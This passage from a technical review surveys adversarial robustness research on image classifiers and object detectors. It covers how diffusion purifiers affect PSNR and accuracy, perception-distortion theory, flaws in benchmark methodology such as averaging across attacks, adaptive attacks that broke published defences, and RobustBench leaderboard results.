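The OSCP paper tests accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, where an attacked image left unpurified would have a PSNR of at least 36.1 dB. At any budget up to 12/255, the unpurified image would have a higher PSNR than the output of any of the three purifiers.

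In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) measured the distance to the clean image before and after purification. They attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and ran three diffusion purifiers. DDPM adds noise and removes it with further random steps, the reverse-only version skips adding noise, and DDIM removes the noise without further randomness. The PSNR column below is calculated from their average L2 distances.

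| Purifier | L2 distance | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.08 → 3.64 | 34.2 → 23.6 | 0.965 → 0.796 |
| Reverse only | 1.15 → 3.08 | 33.7 → 25.1 | 0.965 → 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.08 → 2.81 | 34.2 → 25.9 | 0.964 → 0.869 |

All three purifiers moved the images further from the originals, but with DDPM the classifier correctly labelled 71.9% of attacked images. A stronger attack, described below, reduced this to 23.7%. Liu and Wei also found this increase in distance on ImageNet, with other attacks and with random noise.

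They attribute the protection to the purifier drawing similar images closer together. When they fixed its random numbers and fed it slightly different versions of one picture, the versions' L2 distance from their common centre shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. Clean and attacked versions therefore tend to move a long way in nearly the same direction, so the classifier receives similar pictures. PSNR against the original mostly measures this shared movement, which does little harm, since accuracy on purified clean images is 86%.

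Purification lowered the FID between the attacked and clean image sets, but across purifiers and noise levels, a lower FID did not consistently go with higher robust accuracy either.

### A small leftover error that grows

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, had already found a case where the purifier greatly reduced pixel error without restoring the labels. They trained two denoisers to minimise average pixel error: an autoencoder, which squeezes the image through a narrow middle layer, and a U-Net, which adds connections that carry fine detail past that layer. The table shows results on ImageNet for attacks on the classifier Inception V3, with budgets of 4 and 16 levels out of 255.

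| What the classifier sees | Pixel error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0 | 76.7% |
| Attacked image, 4 levels | 0.0177 | 14.5% |
| Attacked image, 16 levels | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Clean image after U-Net | 0.0150 | 75.3% |
| Attacked image, 4 levels, after U-Net | 0.0140 | 20.0% |
| Attacked image, 16 levels, after U-Net | 0.0164 | 13.8% |
| Attacked image, 16 levels, after autoencoder | 0.0360 | 36.7% |

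At 16 levels, the U-Net removes more than 60% of the pixel error, but accuracy is slightly lower than with no defence. The autoencoder leaves over twice as much error as the U-Net, yet the classifier labels far more of its restored images correctly.

The U-Net makes an error of nearly the same size on clean images, where accuracy is 75.3%, so the size of the leftover error can't explain the lower accuracy on attacked images. The two errors differ in direction. Liao and colleagues compared the perturbation that the U-Net removed with the real one and found that the U-Net typically removed only part of the attack. The rest is a weaker copy of the attack, and in the undefended rows an attack with a quarter of the budget lowers accuracy just as much.

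To see where the damage arises, they followed the error through the classifier. For each layer l they computed

E = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where f_l is the layer's output, x the clean image and x̂ the denoised one. Averaged over 30 images, the error after denoising started well below that of the attacked images but grew from layer to layer. At the top it was close to the error of the attacked images and much larger than the error from random noise. They called this error amplification.

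Liao and colleagues then trained the denoiser to minimise ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖, the difference in the classifier's own response, instead of the pixel error ‖x̂ − x‖. With the classifier's final scores as f_l, accuracy at 16 levels rose from 13.8% to 69.2%, and accuracy on clean images was 76.2%. The denoised images had more pixel noise than the attacked images, so ranking by pixel error would place the new denoiser below no defence at all. They concluded that the denoiser works partly by adding a helpful perturbation of its own. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also builds on the idea of training with the classifier's features.

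The 69.2% was measured against attacks that used the classifier's gradients but ignored the denoiser, as stated in a footnote, so it is not robust accuracy in the current sense. An attacker who also used the denoiser would probably do much better.

### Blurred and sampled restorations

Diffusion purifiers have low PSNR partly because they generate realistic detail. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, distinguish two goals of image restoration, low distortion and high perceptual quality. Distortion is the average error against the original, by any full-reference measure. Perceptual quality is how hard it is to tell restored images from natural ones, regardless of what the original looked like. They prove that lowering the permitted distortion can never improve the best attainable perceptual quality. A method close to the best possible tradeoff can therefore reduce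 error only by making its images less natural.

Suppose noise has hidden whether a pixel in some foliage was black (0) or white (1), and both are equally likely. Setting it to mid-grey (0.5) gives a squared error of 0.25 either way, the lowest possible average, but doing so everywhere blurs the leaves into grey. Choosing black or white at random keeps the leaves crisp, but it is wrong half the time, so the average squared error is 0.5.

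The same factor of two holds in general. The restoration with the lowest mean squared error is the average of all originals that could have produced the degraded image, weighted by their probability. If a method instead draws one of those originals at random, using the same probabilities, the draw and the true original are independent samples from one distribution. Each has an expected squared difference of V from the average, so the expected squared difference between them is 2V. Such draws are distributed exactly like natural images, so perfect naturalness requires at most twice the minimum mean squared error, which lowers PSNR by at most about 3 dB.

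The first improvements in naturalness are cheap. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) set out to find the exact curve, and *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) states the result for squared error:

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)², for P up to P*

D* is the minimum error, P is the Wasserstein distance between the set of restored images and the set of natural images, and P* is that distance for the blurred, lowest-error restoration. Halving P* raises the error by at most 1 dB and adds only a quarter as much error as reducing the distance to zero would.

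A denoiser that minimises squared error tends towards a blurred average of the possible originals, whereas a diffusion purifier produces something closer to a random draw from them. If both start from the same noisy picture, the diffusion purifier could score up to 3 dB lower without being worse at purification. DBLP's lead of 1.9 dB over DiffPure is within that range, although DBLP's much better LPIPS suggests a real difference in fidelity.

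The trade-off between naturalness and likeness to the original can't explain why diffusion purifiers score so far below leaving the attacked image unchanged. At 4/255, the best possible restoration has a PSNR of at least 36 dB, so a perfectly natural one with at least 33 dB must exist in principle. DiffPure reaches only 24 dB. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from the noise it adds, which destroys detail that the attack left intact.

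Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) add classification to the theory in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*. For a fixed classifier, they consider the lowest error rate that any restoration can reach within given limits on distortion and unnaturalness. They prove that tightening either limit can never lower this error rate. The rate may rise or stay the same, so the proof doesn't establish a conflict in any particular case. They recommend optimising classification error directly if the purpose is recognition.

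Restoration provably can't reduce the error of the best possible classifier, because processing an image adds no information about its class. A purifier helps only because the classifier behind it is not ideal for attacked images. The proof assumes that the damage follows a fixed random process, but an attacker who knows the purifier can adapt the damage to it.

### Realism under a strong attack

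Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested whether realism helps against such an attacker. They used CRDR, a neural image compressor with a separate realism setting, and ran PGD for 400 steps with full access to the compressor and classifier. The accuracies below are for 5,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Realism setting | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46.1% | 19.6% | 7.7% | 1.5% |
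| High | 62.0% | 36.9% | 19.2% | 6.5% |

At an attack strength of 4/255, images compressed with the high-realism setting are classified correctly 2.5 times as often as those compressed with the low-realism setting. Some of that advantage is unrelated to the attack, because the high-realism setting also gives better accuracy on clean images. Under attack, the high-realism setting keeps 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism setting keeps 17%, so realism still nearly doubles the share retained.

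Accuracy improved steadily with greater realism over the range tested, but it was highest at an intermediate level of fidelity. If the compressor reproduced its input too faithfully, the perturbation survived, and if it discarded too much, the object became unrecognisable. Räber and colleagues varied the compressors' settings in this analysis and didn't report the PSNR or FID of the outputs, so the results can't show how many decibels of PSNR are lost for a given gain in robustness.

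The comparison of two other compressors, HiFiC and Hyperprior, is harder to interpret. HiFiC is the more realistic one, and it kept 11.8% accuracy at 4/255, against 1.0% for Hyperprior. But its accuracy on clean images was 61.5%, against 78.7% for Hyperprior, which suggests that HiFiC also compressed much more heavily.

Hyperprior's results also show that a weak attack can make a defence look robust. Under 400 steps of PGD at 4/255, its accuracy was 78.9%, almost the same as on clean images. Accuracy was 79.2% when random numbers replaced its gradients, so the real gradients were no more useful to the attacker than random numbers. Accuracy fell to 1.0% under an attack that used the gradients of a second network, which imitates Hyperprior.

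Realism did not help classifiers that were already robust. When Räber and colleagues applied CRDR to the inputs of 11 leading models from *RobustBench*, accuracy fell for every model on both clean and attacked images.

### Re-evaluations of diffusion purifiers

The published robust accuracy of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has fallen from 70.6% to 16.8%, according to Liu and Wei's summary. The original paper reported 70.6% with AutoAttack and approximate gradients. Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reported 46.8% using exact gradients averaged over several random runs of the purifier, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Another group found 45.8%. A 2025 study reported 16.8% after giving the attacker the same random numbers that the purifier would use in the test. The attack budget stayed at 8/255 throughout, so DiffPure's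 PSNR and SSIM would probably have been much the same in each evaluation.

Liu and Wei tested a DDPM purifier and measured 71.9% accuracy under plain PGD, 59.3% with EOT and 23.7% with the random numbers fixed. They argue that EOT is too weak because it optimises against the average of many runs, while the test uses a single run. The correlation between an EOT perturbation and the best perturbation for that run was only 0.17.

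Researchers disagree about whether fixing the random numbers is fair. A deployed purifier can draw new numbers that no attacker could know, so 59.3% may be closer to that attack's result in practice. But the 23.7% shows how much of the protection comes from the purification itself.

Two results suggest that preserving the input well can be a weakness. Lee and Kim tested GDMP, a diffusion purifier, using SSIM to steer its output towards its input. Its accuracy was 93.8% on clean images and 74.0% under BPDA, an attack that replaces the purifier's gradients with an approximation, but only 6.9% under PGD with EOT. In the CMAP paper's tests, DiffBIR, a general image-restoration method, had 94.2% accuracy on clean images but 23.4% under PGD with EOT, compared with 90.3% and 48.3% for DiffPure.

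CMAP had 88.7% and 74.6%. The second figure is probably too favourable, because the attack seems to have used gradients from an ordinary diffusion process instead of CMAP's own search. The paper also includes an attack designed specifically for CMAP and describes the defence as still strongly robust to it.

Purification papers from 2026 still report sizeable gains. *PurSAMERE* (2026) proposes a purifier without randomness, avoiding the dispute about random numbers. On CIFAR-10, raising its purification setting from 2 to 3 lowers accuracy on clean images from 91.2% to 85.7% and raises accuracy under attack from 48.2% to 69.1%. The paper lists 16.8% and 5.0% for two earlier diffusion purifiers. However, it tests its purifier with a form of BPDA, an attack that was far too weak against GDMP, so exact gradients might give a lower figure. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 29.9% on CIFAR-100 under L-infinity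 attacks for its most robust version, so purification is still far from a solution on harder datasets.

Many of these tests are small because strong attacks require a lot of computation. *NADD* (2026) measures robust accuracy on 512 images, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Räber and colleagues attacked a shortened version of Lee and Kim's purifier on only 64 ImageNet images, and this took two days on two high-end graphics processors. They estimated that its accuracy at 8/255 was about 20%.

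### Restoring a quality score

Likeness to the original also predicted success poorly when Gushchin and colleagues tested purifiers that protect no-reference quality scores against attacks that ignore the defence. They measured likeness as SSIM + PSNR/40 and success as the scores' rank correlation with human ratings.

| Defence | Likeness | Correlation under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93 | 0.453 |
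| Shrinking and enlarging | 1.77 | 0.396 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.74 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 1.62 | 0.718 |
| DiffPure | 1.52 | 0.549 |
| Mirroring | 0.55 | 0.710 |

Images left undefended are the most like the originals. Shrinking and enlarging the image gives the next-best likeness, but both this and blur make the quality scores less accurate than they are with no defence. Mirroring has the lowest likeness of the 17 purifiers but the second-highest correlation. It loses nothing from the photograph, but the pixels no longer line up with the original's, and Gushchin and colleagues acknowledge that their likeness score doesn't suit such changes.

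DiffPure ranks only twelfth of the 17 in likeness to the original. But in *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* (2024), people compared the visual quality of purified images, and DiffPure-based defences were among the three methods they preferred. This fits the trade-off between distortion and naturalness, although the two studies may have used different images and settings.

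### Which baselines a restoration table needs

A table of restored images should include a row for the attacked images before restoration, with their similarity scores and classification accuracy. Without that row, readers can't tell whether a PSNR of 26 dB is an improvement. *DBLP* has a row labelled as the adversarial image, with a PSNR of 26.17 dB, but it compares the purified image with the attacked one, so it isn't this baseline. By PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, DBLP's outputs are slightly closer to the attacked images than to the clean ones.

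The table should also include clean images that have passed through the defence. The classifier's accuracy on these images is the standard accuracy that most papers already report, and their similarity to the originals shows how much the purifier changes an image when there is no adversarial perturbation to remove.

Researchers can also compare the purified attacked image with the purified clean image. Gushchin and colleagues do this for quality scores, which isolates what remains of the attack. Their other measure compares the purified attacked image's score with the clean original's, so it also includes the purifier's side effects.

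PSNR between the two purified versions would separate these effects in the same way if both runs used the same random numbers. When Liu and Wei let the random numbers vary, the distance of the purified versions from their common centre rose from 0.24 to 3.28, so using different random numbers would hide most of the attack's effect behind the purifier's own variation.

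## Ranking classifier defences by accuracy under attack

DiffPure's published accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 16.8% in three years, although the attack budget stayed the same. A ranking of defences by accuracy under attack therefore depends on how well each one was attacked, and researchers have tried several times to standardise the attacks.

*RobustBench* defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Leaving the image unchanged is allowed, so robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy on clean images. It also can't rise when the perturbation budget grows. A table that breaks either rule contains an error or relies on a weak attack.

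Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. Some of those images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed, so the published robust accuracy is an upper bound, which a stronger attack can lower. A mathematical proof gives a lower bound, but it is usually far below the upper bound. An exception is a small network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, but labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

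When a defence is tested against several attacks, an image should count as safe only if it is classified correctly under all of them. If two attacks each leave 60% of the images correctly classified, the share classified correctly under both can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

### Averages and worst cases

Ling and colleagues built DEEPSEC, an early platform for common comparison, in 2019. Its project page, DeepSec's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks and 13 defences. The accompanying paper compared the defences by their average accuracy over the attacks. Carlini, in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, objected that security depends on the worst case, because the attacker chooses the attack. These invented accuracies show how much the choice can matter:

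| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Average | Lowest | Images surviving all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 82% | 80% | 78% | 12% | 63% | 12% | 11% |
| Q | 56% | 54% | 52% | 50% | 53% | 50% | 47% |

P's average accuracy is ten points higher than Q's, but anyone who wants to defeat P will use attack 4. The average also depends on which attacks the researchers include. A fifth attack that hardly works, leaving P at 90% and Q at 85%, would raise both averages by about six points without making either defence safer. Adding an attack can never raise the figures in the last column.

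In DEEPSEC, a defence called NAT had the best average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. According to Carlini, earlier attacks had shown NAT to be weaker than adversarial training with PGD under every distance measure. DEEPSEC also averaged across norms, so its score measured accuracy against an attacker who picks a norm at random, then an attack at random.

The other main objection was that the attacks were not tailored to the defences. DEEPSEC computed adversarial examples on an undefended model and tested them on each defended one. This measures whether perturbations transfer between models, not how well a defence resists a direct attack.

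Some results also reflected faulty code. DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for the one-step attack FGSM on handwritten digits, but Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. DEEPSEC's version of PGD adversarial training used too small a network and trained it for 20 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 83. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that public libraries still often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and that researchers don't enforce computing budgets consistently.

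Even correct attacks can give misleading success rates if the denominators differ. DEEPSEC reported success rates of 39% for an attack called LLC and 16.3% for ILLC, a stronger, iterative version. But it tested LLC only on the 134 images that had fooled the undefended model, and ILLC on all 1,000, so LLC succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on 163. DEEPSEC also gave no margins of error. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so two runs would differ by ten points or more about three times in ten.

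DEEPSEC's developers argued in a GitHub discussion with Carlini (2019) that nobody can prove an adaptive attack is the best one, and that users could run the platform's attacks on most defended models by replacing the model file. The first point is true of every attack, which is why robust accuracy is an upper bound, but it doesn't justify a looser bound when a tighter one is available. Replacing the model file would have fixed the replay problem for users who did it, but not for the published results. It also wouldn't have made the attacks adaptive, because they stay the same for every defence.

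### Accuracy at every budget

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), Dong, Fu and colleagues tested 16 models with 15 attacks, most of which they ran directly on the defended models. They plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget instead of choosing one budget. For each image, they searched for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeded, and the curve shows the share of images still classified correctly at each budget.

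These curves can cross. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had higher accuracy than standard PGD adversarial training at an L-infinity budget of 0.05, but lower accuracy at 0.15. Dong and colleagues conclude that a comparison at one budget can't establish which defence is better. Their example is limited evidence against ordinary comparisons, because 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the usual budget. Carlini had criticised DEEPSEC's budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, on the same dataset, as too large.

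In their results, two models also change order at smaller budgets. These are Convex, whose training includes a proof of robustness, and RSE, which adds random noise inside the network. Against BIM, an iterative attack much like PGD, half of Convex's images had failed at a budget of 0.016 and half of RSE's at 0.018, so RSE was ahead at about 0.017 (4.3/255). At 8/255, Convex was ahead, with 34.3% accuracy to RSE's 23.5%. A paper that reported the median distance to an adversarial example would therefore rank RSE higher, while one that reported accuracy at 8/255 would rank Convex higher.

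The choice of attack can affect accuracy more than the perturbation budget does. These accuracies are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. FGSM and BIM use the model's gradients, while NES and NATTACK only query the model for its output scores. ADP trains several networks to produce different outputs.

| Defence | Clean images | FGSM | BIM | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
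| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| Convex | 66.3% | 36.6% | 34.3% | 44.0% | 33.1% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 29.0% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| ADP | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 2.4% |

ADP ties with PGD adversarial training under FGSM but trails it by 46 points under NATTACK. RSE ranks first under NES and fourth under BIM. Dong and colleagues think RSE resists NES because its random outputs spoil the attacker's estimate of the gradient. RSE has a higher average accuracy than Convex over the four attacks (45.2% against 37.0%) but a lower minimum (23.5% against 33.1%), so the reversal in the invented table also happens with real defences.

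A second set of curves plots accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. On this measure, a defence that fails after 100 steps is more resistant than one that fails after ten, even if both end at zero accuracy. The difference matters if each query costs the attacker money or risks detection, but it matters little if the attacker has a copy of the model.

Even the lowest figures in the table are probably too high. RobustBench lists 44.04% for PGD adversarial training and 53.08% for TRADES, 4.3 and 2.7 points below their lowest values in the table. RobustBench appears to have tested the same two models, judging by their accuracy on clean images.

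### Defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all newly published defences came with an adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 defences they took from three leading machine-learning conferences. Their attacks reduced most of the defences to the accuracy of an undefended model. They contacted the developers of all 13, and all but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked. The remaining team didn't respond.

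The successful attacks used known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new defence. Others used the wrong loss function, which is the number an attack is designed to increase. In several papers, a perturbation could reach the highest possible loss without fooling the defence, so more computing power would not have helped those attacks.

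A defence's measured robust accuracy can vary widely with the attack used, as it did for k-Winners-Take-All. This defence keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the network's response changes abruptly and its gradients give an attacker little guidance. The original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. *RobustBench* measured 18.5% with its standard attacks, then 7.4% after restarting a random search 30 times. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another version of the defence to 0.16%.

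They also found that combining a new defence with adversarial training often made models less robust than adversarial training alone did. In these cases, the attack used to generate the training examples was too weak against the combined model, so the model did not learn to resist strong attacks.

All 13 defences failed, but this doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose papers that illustrated different ideas instead of drawing them at random. They did fix the list beforehand and report every case. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences.

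Similar failures have continued. SABRE's developers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traces this result to a bug in the evaluation code that hid useful gradients from the attacker. Correcting one line reduced SABRE's robust accuracy to 0%. The developers then added a component that their paper hadn't described, but this also had a bug, and changing one more line took robust accuracy below the baseline. A leading security conference had accepted the paper, although Carlini (2024) points out in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the paper's own figures already showed that the evaluation had gone wrong.

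### The RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench*, introduced in 2020, takes the opposite approach to Tramèr and colleagues and runs the same attacks on every model. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the budget is 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2, and each norm has its own leaderboard. On ImageNet, the L-infinity budget is 4/255. The standard test is AutoAttack, which consists of four attacks:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises the usual training error.
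2. The same method with a loss that doesn't change if the model multiplies all its scores by a constant.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class.
4. Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the previous attacks, so the accuracy reflects the worst case for each image. The organisers run the test themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures.

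A fixed set of attacks gives reliable results only for suitable models, so *RobustBench* excludes three kinds of defence: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that use random numbers when classifying, and those that run an optimisation loop for each image. These features often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. The rules exclude DiffPure and most other diffusion purifiers, so their quality can't be judged from their absence from the leaderboard.

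AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Square Attack has less information about the model than the gradient attacks do, so it shouldn't find much that they missed. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading. The leaderboard accepts results from outside attacks and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

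In April 2026, a large network by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million synthetic images, led the CIFAR-10 L-infinity board. The table shows it alongside some of the models whose figures have changed. MeanSparse is an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. RaWideResNet is another adversarially trained network. MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, and Stable Neural ODE adds a block designed to damp small disturbances.

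| Model | Clean images | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse improves both networks when robustness is measured by AutoAttack alone, and one of the two versions would lead the leaderboard. However, attacks that replace the add-on's gradients with an approximation lower both versions' robust accuracy below that of the original networks. The same happens with the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard. MeanSparse appears to raise its robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, but the lowest known figure with MeanSparse is 42.25%. These figures are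 all upper bounds, so they remove the evidence that MeanSparse helps but don't prove that it does harm.

According to RobustBench's website, its restrictions mostly make it possible to estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks. The leaderboard gives this some support. Of its 98 defended models, only five have a lowest known figure more than 0.2 points below their AutoAttack result: the last two in the table, the two MeanSparse versions and k-Winners-Take-All. All five have an unusual component, whereas AutoAttack's figures for ordinary adversarially trained networks have barely changed. However, few people may have tried to design special attacks for the lower-ranked models, which may be why some of their figures have stayed stable.

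The best robust accuracy has risen by about 30 points since the first PGD-trained model in 2018. Some of that progress comes from larger networks and more data rather than new defensive ideas. One 2021 method, trained on the same million synthetic images, reaches 56.66% with a small network and 64.58% with a large one. A new defence can therefore outrank an older one by using a bigger network. The newest entries date from 2024, so the top entry on the leaderboard isn't necessarily the best defence available in 2026.

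### What one norm leaves out

A classifier's rank on the L-infinity leaderboard is weak evidence of its accuracy under other norms, and good results under a second norm don't guarantee good results under a third. Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training against L-infinity perturbations also helped against L2 perturbations. In Tran and colleagues' tests, the L-infinity-trained classifier likewise kept its accuracy under an L2 limit, but its accuracy fell to 10.7% under an L1 limit.

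The board also doesn't cover large changes that leave the true class obvious, such as a rotation, a new colour or a sticker on the object. *RobustBench* has separate boards for common corruptions such as blur. Those boards do use average accuracy, which makes sense because nobody is choosing the worst corruption. But average accuracy on blurred images doesn't show how accurate a classifier would be if an attacker designed the blur.

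The leaderboard also doesn't show how the attacked images look. Two classifiers can have the same robust accuracy at 8/255 even if faint grain fools one and conspicuous blotches fool the other. To compare how visible an attacker's changes must be, researchers would have to score the images that fool each classifier as well as count them.

### Object detectors and the meaning of epsilon

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. Until recently, object detection had no common benchmark like *RobustBench*, and papers on attacks didn't agree on the meaning of epsilon. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes three uses of the term. The attack EBAD uses epsilon to limit the whole perturbation, while CAA uses it to limit each step, so the total can be larger.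 OSFD with an epsilon of 5 produces changes of up to 7 levels out of 255.

Winter and colleagues therefore ran the attacks on the same photographs and measured the finished images with L2, L-infinity, SSIM and LPIPS. OSFD had the smallest L-infinity distance, 7, but its average LPIPS was 0.19, compared with 0.11 for EBAD at a budget of 10. They conclude that L-infinity does not capture how visible a change is and that LPIPS is the most suitable measure.

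Resizing may explain part of the LPIPS gap between OSFD and EBAD. OSFD resizes images while it runs, and the researchers measured L-infinity at the attack's own resolution but LPIPS after resizing the images back. Resizing alone can raise LPIPS. In an earlier example, cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074, nearly the whole gap. Running clean photographs through the same resizing would show how much of the 0.19 comes from the attack. The researchers also ran no test with viewers, so the judgement that LPIPS matches visibility rests on their own inspection and earlier work.

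Measures of damage disagree as well. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), combines finding objects with naming them. Winter and colleagues added one score for finding objects, whatever their names, and another for the share of objects that the detector both finds and names correctly. When CAA and OSFD had direct access to the detector Faster R-CNN, each reduced its mAP by 95.7%. But OSFD reduced the finding score by 97.5%, against 59.7% for CAA, while CAA reduced the naming score by 80.7%, against 72.9% for OSFD. A defence that helps the detector find objects might therefore do well against OSFD and poorly against CAA. (The finding and naming scores for two other detectors, FCOS and Mask R-CNN, are identical for every attack, so one row is probably a copying error.)

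The way researchers process images can determine whether an attack seems to work. The AFOG attack reduced one detector's mAP to 13.2% at the image size used by the attack, but mAP was 66.6% after researchers returned the images to their original size. A defence tested only on the resized-back images would seem to resist the attack, even though resizing had already removed most of the attack's effect.

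The ranking of detectors also depends on which model the attacker uses to compute the perturbation. DINO, a transformer-based detector, resisted attacks best, and Winter and colleagues report that attacks transfer poorly to it from older convolutional networks. OSFD perturbations computed on two convolutional detectors reduced DINO's mAP by 27.3% and 15.4%, while those computed on Mask R-CNN, which uses a related transformer as its backbone, reduced it by 40.2%. None of the attacks used DINO's own gradients, so its lead was tested only against attackers without access to it. The most robust defence they trained had learned from a mixture of strong attacks with different aims.

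### Predicting a defence's response from image scores

If similarity scores could predict which attacked images get past a defence, researchers could use them to choose a varied set of test attacks. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with MagNet and Squeezer, two defences that try to flag adversarial images. They ran ten attacks in 222 configurations on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, which gave 18,062 images that fooled a classifier. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from an image's similarity scores whether each defence would flag it.

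| Information given to the predictor | Accuracy for MagNet | Accuracy for Squeezer |
|---|---|---|
| L0 alone | 69.5% | 73.3% |
| L2 alone | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| PSNR-B alone (PSNR adjusted for blocky artefacts) | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| All four norms | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| All eight image-quality scores | 93.6% | 94.9% |

The eight quality scores beat the four norms by only two to three points, and one of the eight, mean squared error, is just L2 on another scale. The high accuracies may partly reflect repetition in the data. All the images come from the same 100 photographs, and many differ only in an attack's settings, so a test image could easily have a near-copy in the training data.

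In a harder test, the predictor was trained without one attack and then tested on it. It was right every time for BIM. For CW2, an attack that searches for small L2 changes, it was right for only 40.4% of images with MagNet and 31.9% with Squeezer, both worse than a coin toss. The relation between scores and detection that held for the other nine attacks had more or less reversed for CW2.

Puccetti and colleagues also give examples of images with nearly identical norms and opposite results. Two have an L2 distance of 33.87, L1 distances within 0.2% of each other and largest changes of 0.867 and 0.864, yet both defences flagged one and missed the other. But an L2 distance of 33.87 on such a small picture gives a PSNR of about 4 dB, so these images are badly damaged and far outside any usual perturbation limit. The examples show that norms can't determine a defence's response, but not how often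 similar norms give opposite results when perturbations are small.

The ten attacks targeted only the classifier, so none was designed to evade MagNet or Squeezer. Like CW2, an adaptive attack would be new to the predictor, and its designer would look for images that the defences miss.

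## What a fair comparison requires

Two protective perturbations usually differ in more than one way. If one disrupts edits more but is also easier to see, their ranking depends on whether researchers compare them at the same norm budget, the same measured visibility, or the same level of protection.

| Held equal | Question it answers | Methods it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Norm budget | Which method protects best if no pixel value may change by more than a set amount? | Methods that use the whole budget on nearly every pixel |
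| Measured visibility | How much protection does an owner get for the distortion they accept? | Methods that optimise the visibility score, or make changes it misses |
| Protective effect | How much distortion must an owner accept for the protection they need? | Methods that optimise the score used for the effect |

An equal budget suits defences that protect a classifier, because the budget limits how much the attacker can change an image. These defences usually reduce accuracy on clean images, so researchers should also compare them at the same clean accuracy. For protective perturbations, a comparison at equal visibility or equal effect is closer to the decision the picture's owner has to make.

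Matching by visibility requires a visibility score, and the choice of score can change how a method must be adjusted. In Gu and colleagues' tests at 8/255, one version of PhotoGuard has the worst PSNR of seven methods, 31.7 dB against 35.4 dB for their own method, SPIN. But its LPIPS is better than SPIN's, at 0.093 against 0.119. Researchers would therefore have to weaken PhotoGuard to match SPIN's PSNR but strengthen it to match SPIN's LPIPS. PhotoGuard's scores showed the same split on Abdel Magid and colleagues' portraits, so it probably isn't specific to one dataset.

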